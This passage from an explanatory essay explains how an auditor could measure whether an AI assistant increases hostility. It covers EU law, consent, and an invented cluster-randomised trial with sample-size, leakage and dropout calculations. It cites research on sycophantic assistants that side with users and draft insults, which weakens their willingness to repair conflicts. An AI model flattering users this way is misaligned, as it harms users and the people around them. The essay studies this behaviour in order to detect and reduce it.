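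The Act's categories don't fit AI assistants well. It defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' information to the public, which a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't do. A chatbot that searches the web is closer to the definition of a search engine, and OpenAI has reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, far above the threshold for designation. But even designation as a search engine might not cover a conversation about a user's sister in which ChatGPT didn't search the web. Article 40 applies only to services on the Commission's public list of designated services, so an auditor should check that list first.

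The Digital Services Act can more easily cover an assistant built into a designated platform than a standalone one. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of its chatbot, Grok. The EU's separate AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate the models behind assistants and to appoint outside experts to help, but it doesn't give researchers a right to data like the one in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act.

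### People who never enrolled

A participant can agree to install a browser extension, but the feed it reads contains posts by friends who have not agreed to be studied. A chat log may likewise describe a user's sister in detail without her consent. An auditor can reduce the intrusion by scoring posts on the participant's own device and collecting only the scores. To survey friends, the auditor can ask participants to forward an invitation, so that the auditor learns a friend's name only if the friend accepts. However, the friends who accept may be the ones who still get on with the participant, so the survey would tend to miss any friendships that an assistant had damaged.

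Public posts raise the same issue. In their study of a Reddit forum, Do and colleagues acknowledge that people who wrote there about grief may not have expected researchers to read it. They published only community-level figures, with no usernames or individual posts. Natural experiments don't expose anyone to a new risk, since the auditor changes nothing. An experiment that treats a whole school does expose pupils to new risk, and those who decline to take part may still be affected through classmates who accepted. The dispute over Facebook's 2014 paper showed that critics won't accept agreement to a company's terms of service as consent. An auditor would do better to seek approval from an ethics board and tell the whole community about the trial.

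Companies can limit research even when they cooperate. Condom-Tibau and colleagues describe partnerships between platforms and academics as rare and highly selective, and Meta changed its algorithm during its 2020 research collaboration. The Digital Services Act gives researchers more independence, because those who receive internal data must commit to publishing their results free of charge. In a voluntary partnership, an auditor should get equivalent terms in writing before the first user is assigned, including the right to publish without the company's approval, a copy of the assignment records, and notice of any product change during the trial.

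## A worked audit with numbers

The following case is invented. A messaging app in a country of 10 million adults includes an assistant that suggests replies and gives advice about quarrels. Half of the adults use the assistant. The other half leave it off or don't have the app. Relatives of users complain that the assistant takes the user's side in every argument, and a regulator asks an auditor whether it is making people more hostile. The company agrees to run a trial, which an auditor usually has no power to order.

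The suspicion is plausible. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people were less willing to repair a conflict after reading a flattering assistant's reply about it than after reading a less flattering one. Their willingness was 28% lower in an experiment with hypothetical chats and 10% lower in one with live chats. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's perspective. But these are users' stated intentions, which don't show that anyone around them became angrier.

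### What the auditor writes down first

The harm is hostility, measured by a survey of how angry people are with others in their lives and how often they have recently insulted someone or cut someone off. The population is all 10 million adults, including those who have never opened the app. The main measurement comes six months after the trial starts, with an earlier one at three months.

The treatment is a safer version of the assistant, which asks how the other person might see the quarrel and won't draft insults. The control group keeps the current version, so the trial exposes no one to added risk. The global treatment effect is average hostility if every user had the current version, minus average hostility if every user had the safer one. A positive number means the current version does harm. The trial may understate the harm already done, because some of it may persist even after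 users switch to the safer version.

### The smallest effect that matters

The auditor also has to decide what size of effect would be too small to act on. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) say in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that there is no universal rule for this, but researchers should justify their choice and state it prominently.

The auditor chooses 0.03 standard deviations. If hostility follows a bell curve and 5% of adults are hostile enough to threaten people, a shift of that size would raise the share to about 5.3%, or 32,000 more people. A change to a feed can also produce a shift of about that size. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to rerank the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X users for six months. Its five alternative algorithms together reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. As part of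 that reduction, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties fell by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. That gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical reason for a particular threshold can use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. That would be a bad rule for an audit, because a company could raise the threshold for acceptable harm by running a smaller trial.

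### How many people the trial needs

Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard formula. With outcomes in standard deviations, the number of people in each arm (the treatment group or the control group) is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Δ is the effect to detect. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, an 80% chance of a significant result if the true effect is Δ. The first part of the formula gives about 17,400 people per arm for a Δ of 0.03. Halving Δ would quadruple that number.

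The part in square brackets is the design effect, which corrects for the similarity of people in the same cluster. n is the number of people measured in each cluster, and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, the share of all variation in the outcome that lies between clusters. If the auditor surveys 200 people per cluster and ρ is 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.02 = 4.98. The trial then needs about 87,000 people, or 434 clusters, per arm.

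The intra-cluster correlation of 0.02 is an informed guess. *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation coefficients in school-based cluster randomised controlled trials* (Parker, Nunns and colleagues, 2025) reports 529 such correlations, calculated from five British trials. For outcomes that pupils reported about themselves, the median was 0.016 and 90% of the values lay between 0 and 0.05. But correlations reached about 0.1 for experiences that pupils shared, such as the atmosphere at school. Hostility could behave like a shared experience, especially if it is contagious. With a correlation of 0.05, the trial would need 955 clusters per arm instead of 434.

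### What leakage costs

The table uses the earlier formula for leakage, which is the influence that crosses between clusters. The calculations assume that people adopt half of any change in their friends' average hostility and that the true global effect is 0.03.

| Share of ties inside clusters | Measured effect | Clusters per arm | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.030 | 434 | 87,000 |
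| 80% | 0.025 | 625 | 125,000 |
| 45% | 0.019 | 1,043 | 209,000 |
| 20% | 0.017 | 1,407 | 281,000 |

The 45% row corresponds to the Kuaishou clusters in *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*. In this example, the app's 6 million users form 3,000 clusters of about 2,000 people, and 80% of ties connect people in the same cluster.

Surveying more people in each cluster would barely help. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) shows that the number of clusters per arm must exceed ρ times the sample size needed for independent people, however many people each cluster contains. Detecting an effect of 0.025 requires about 25,100 independent people per arm, so the minimum is about 500 clusters per arm.

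Surveying fewer people in more clusters is much cheaper. With 50 people surveyed per cluster, the design effect falls to 1.98, and each arm needs 995 clusters but only about 50,000 people instead of 125,000. The company can still give the safer version to everyone in a treated cluster and survey only 50 of them.

Adjusting for a survey taken before the trial reduces the required sample size further. Suppose the correlation between the two surveys is 0.8 for clusters' underlying averages and 0.5 for individuals' differences from those averages. The trial then needs 572 clusters, or 28,600 people, per arm, according to a formula Rutterford and colleagues give for this design.

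That is enough to detect harm, but showing that any harm is too small to matter takes a slightly larger sample. Lakens's formula for this replaces 1.96 + 0.84 with 1.645 + 1.28, which raises the sample size by about 9%. The auditor therefore plans for 624 clusters and 31,200 completed surveys per arm. Some clusters will return more surveys than others, and *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023) suggests that 25% more clusters can protect against this variation. The figures below don't include these extra clusters.

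### People who don't use the assistant

In each cluster, 25 of the 50 completed surveys should come from people who don't use the assistant. Users can forward an invitation to contacts who don't have the app, and the auditor counts those contacts as part of the user's cluster. Since these contacts have no version of the assistant themselves, any difference in their answers between the arms is a spillover effect.

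The auditor must recruit non-users before randomly choosing which clusters get the safer version. Hemming and Taljaard warn that if recruiters already know the assignments when they enroll people, the bias can run in any direction and make a trial little better than an observational study. Here, users with the safer version might stay on good terms with more of their difficult relatives and so invite them to the survey. The safer version would then appear to make non-users angrier.

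The survey of non-users is less sensitive than the overall comparison. In the model behind the table, a global effect of 0.03 is the average of 0.045 among users and 0.015 among non-users. When a fifth of ties cross clusters, leakage lowers the measured effects to 0.040 and 0.010. Both fall by 0.005, but that is a third of the effect among non-users. With 25 non-users per cluster, the trial has 80% power to detect a difference among them only if it is at least about 0.031. Detecting 0.010 would take more than nine times as many clusters, so a trial large enough to detect the overall harm can easily miss its spread to non-users.

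### Checks, registration and stopping early

Dropout is a serious problem when the effect is this small. If the angriest 1% of the control group stopped answering and nobody else did, that group's average would fall by 0.027 standard deviations, which would hide nearly all of a true effect of 0.03. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last, though they found no sign that dropout differed between groups. At that rate, the auditor would have to recruit about 225 people per cluster to end up with 50. Accounts are easier to keep track of than survey respondents. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* lost only 7,018 of 80,154 accounts, but posts don't show how people feel.

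The auditor compares the arms on response rates and on how hostile the people who answered the last survey had been in the first. The first survey came before the trial, so a clear difference in that earlier hostility would suggest that different kinds of people had dropped out of each arm. The survey also asks about something the assistant shouldn't affect, such as whether people have been to the dentist in the past six months. If the answers differ between the arms by more than chance would explain, something is wrong with the sample or the survey.

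To check for leakage, the company calculates what share of the messages each person receives from assistant users come from people with the safer version. This share should be about 80 percentage points higher in treated clusters than in control clusters. If the gap is only 60 points, the measured effect will be further below the global effect than planned. The Nigerian hate-speech trial also tried to prevent leakage by deleting and reposting its video advertisements whenever someone interacted with them, so that likes and reposts wouldn't carry them to the control group.

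Before the trial starts, the auditor publishes a plan that names one main outcome, one main date, the 0.03 threshold and the analysis of non-users. Stray and colleagues registered ten primary outcomes. With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, there would be a 40% chance that at least one looked significant.

The plan also includes rules for stopping early. Testing at the 5% level at both three and six months would raise the chance of a false alarm to about 8%, so the auditor stops at three months only if the difference has a p-value below 0.001. The company then gives the safer version to everyone if it is clearly better, or withdraws it if it is clearly worse. The auditor can also stop at any time if there are credible reports that the safer version has seriously hurt someone. The drawback of stopping early is that a harm that spreads slowly may not have reached most non-users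 after three months.

### Three possible results

The table shows three results the trial might produce, in standard deviations with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Everyone | People who don't use the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Clear effect | 0.050 (0.033 to 0.067) | 0.030 (0.008 to 0.052) |
| Precise null | 0.002 (−0.015 to 0.019) | 0.001 (−0.021 to 0.023) |
| Too wide to decide | 0.020 (−0.005 to 0.045) | 0.010 (−0.018 to 0.038) |

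**A clear effect.** The current version makes people more hostile than the safer one does, and the difference is large enough to matter because the whole interval is above 0.03. Hostility also differs among people who have neither version, which shows that the harm spreads. If the interval for this second difference had included zero, the auditor could have reported the harm but not its spread.

Under the assumptions of Eckles and colleagues, a cluster trial gives a lower bound on the global effect, so the auditor can report a best estimate of at least 0.05. The effect on non-users is measured too imprecisely for the leakage model to support a more specific estimate. In that model, an effect of 0.03 on non-users implies that people adopt 75% of the change in their friends' hostility, which would make the global effect 0.08. But the bottom of the non-users' interval implies a global effect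 only slightly above 0.05, and the top implies one that grows without limit.

The result is enough to recommend the safer version for everyone. It doesn't show whether users became angrier and took it out on their friends, or just sent hostile messages that the assistant had drafted. The company could test these explanations separately by randomly changing only the drafts, or only the advice. The trial also doesn't show whether people would be better off with no assistant, since both arms had one.

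Lakens's method tests whether the effect is significantly below the upper threshold and significantly above the lower one. At the 5% level, this means checking that the whole 90% interval lies between the thresholds. Here the interval runs from −0.012 to 0.016. Because of leakage, a global effect of 0.03 corresponds to a measured effect of 0.025, so the auditor must compare the interval with 0.025. The interval passes the test, which makes the result a precise null.

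The auditor can conclude that switching everyone to the safer version would change average hostility by less than 0.03, but only if the leakage model is roughly right. If people adopted more than about 80% of any change in their friends' hostility, a true global effect of 0.03 could produce this result. The trial can't determine whether influence is that strong, because both measured effects are close to zero and their ratio therefore provides almost no information about it.

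The null result also doesn't show that hostility never spreads. A spillover of 0.02 to non-users is still possible, and an average near zero could combine a benefit to users with a harm to their friends. The two versions might also be equally harmful. If the assistant isn't yet available in some regions, a staged release there could test what happens when people first get it, including any harm that doesn't reverse.

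**An interval too wide to decide.** The third result is compatible with no harm and with harm well above the threshold. Its interval is wide because the intra-cluster correlation turned out to be 0.1 instead of 0.02. Reporting this as "no effect" would be a common mistake. Lakens found those words in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the conclusion only on a nonsignificant result.

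The auditor can't say whether the assistant causes harm or whether the harm spreads. A second trial would need about 1,280 clusters per arm for 80% power, which is possible because the app has 3,000. Without the survey before the trial, it would need more than 2,500 per arm, which the app doesn't have, and collecting more answers per cluster couldn't make up the shortfall. The auditor could also combine the result with similar trials on other apps, since Lakens notes that usually only a meta-analysis will have enough data to rule out very small effects.

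The regulator may not want to wait. If the safer version costs little and users like it just as much, adopting it could be sensible even while the harm is unproven. The auditor should then describe the change as a precaution and ask the company to introduce it to one group of clusters at a time, in random order, so that the rollout provides more evidence.
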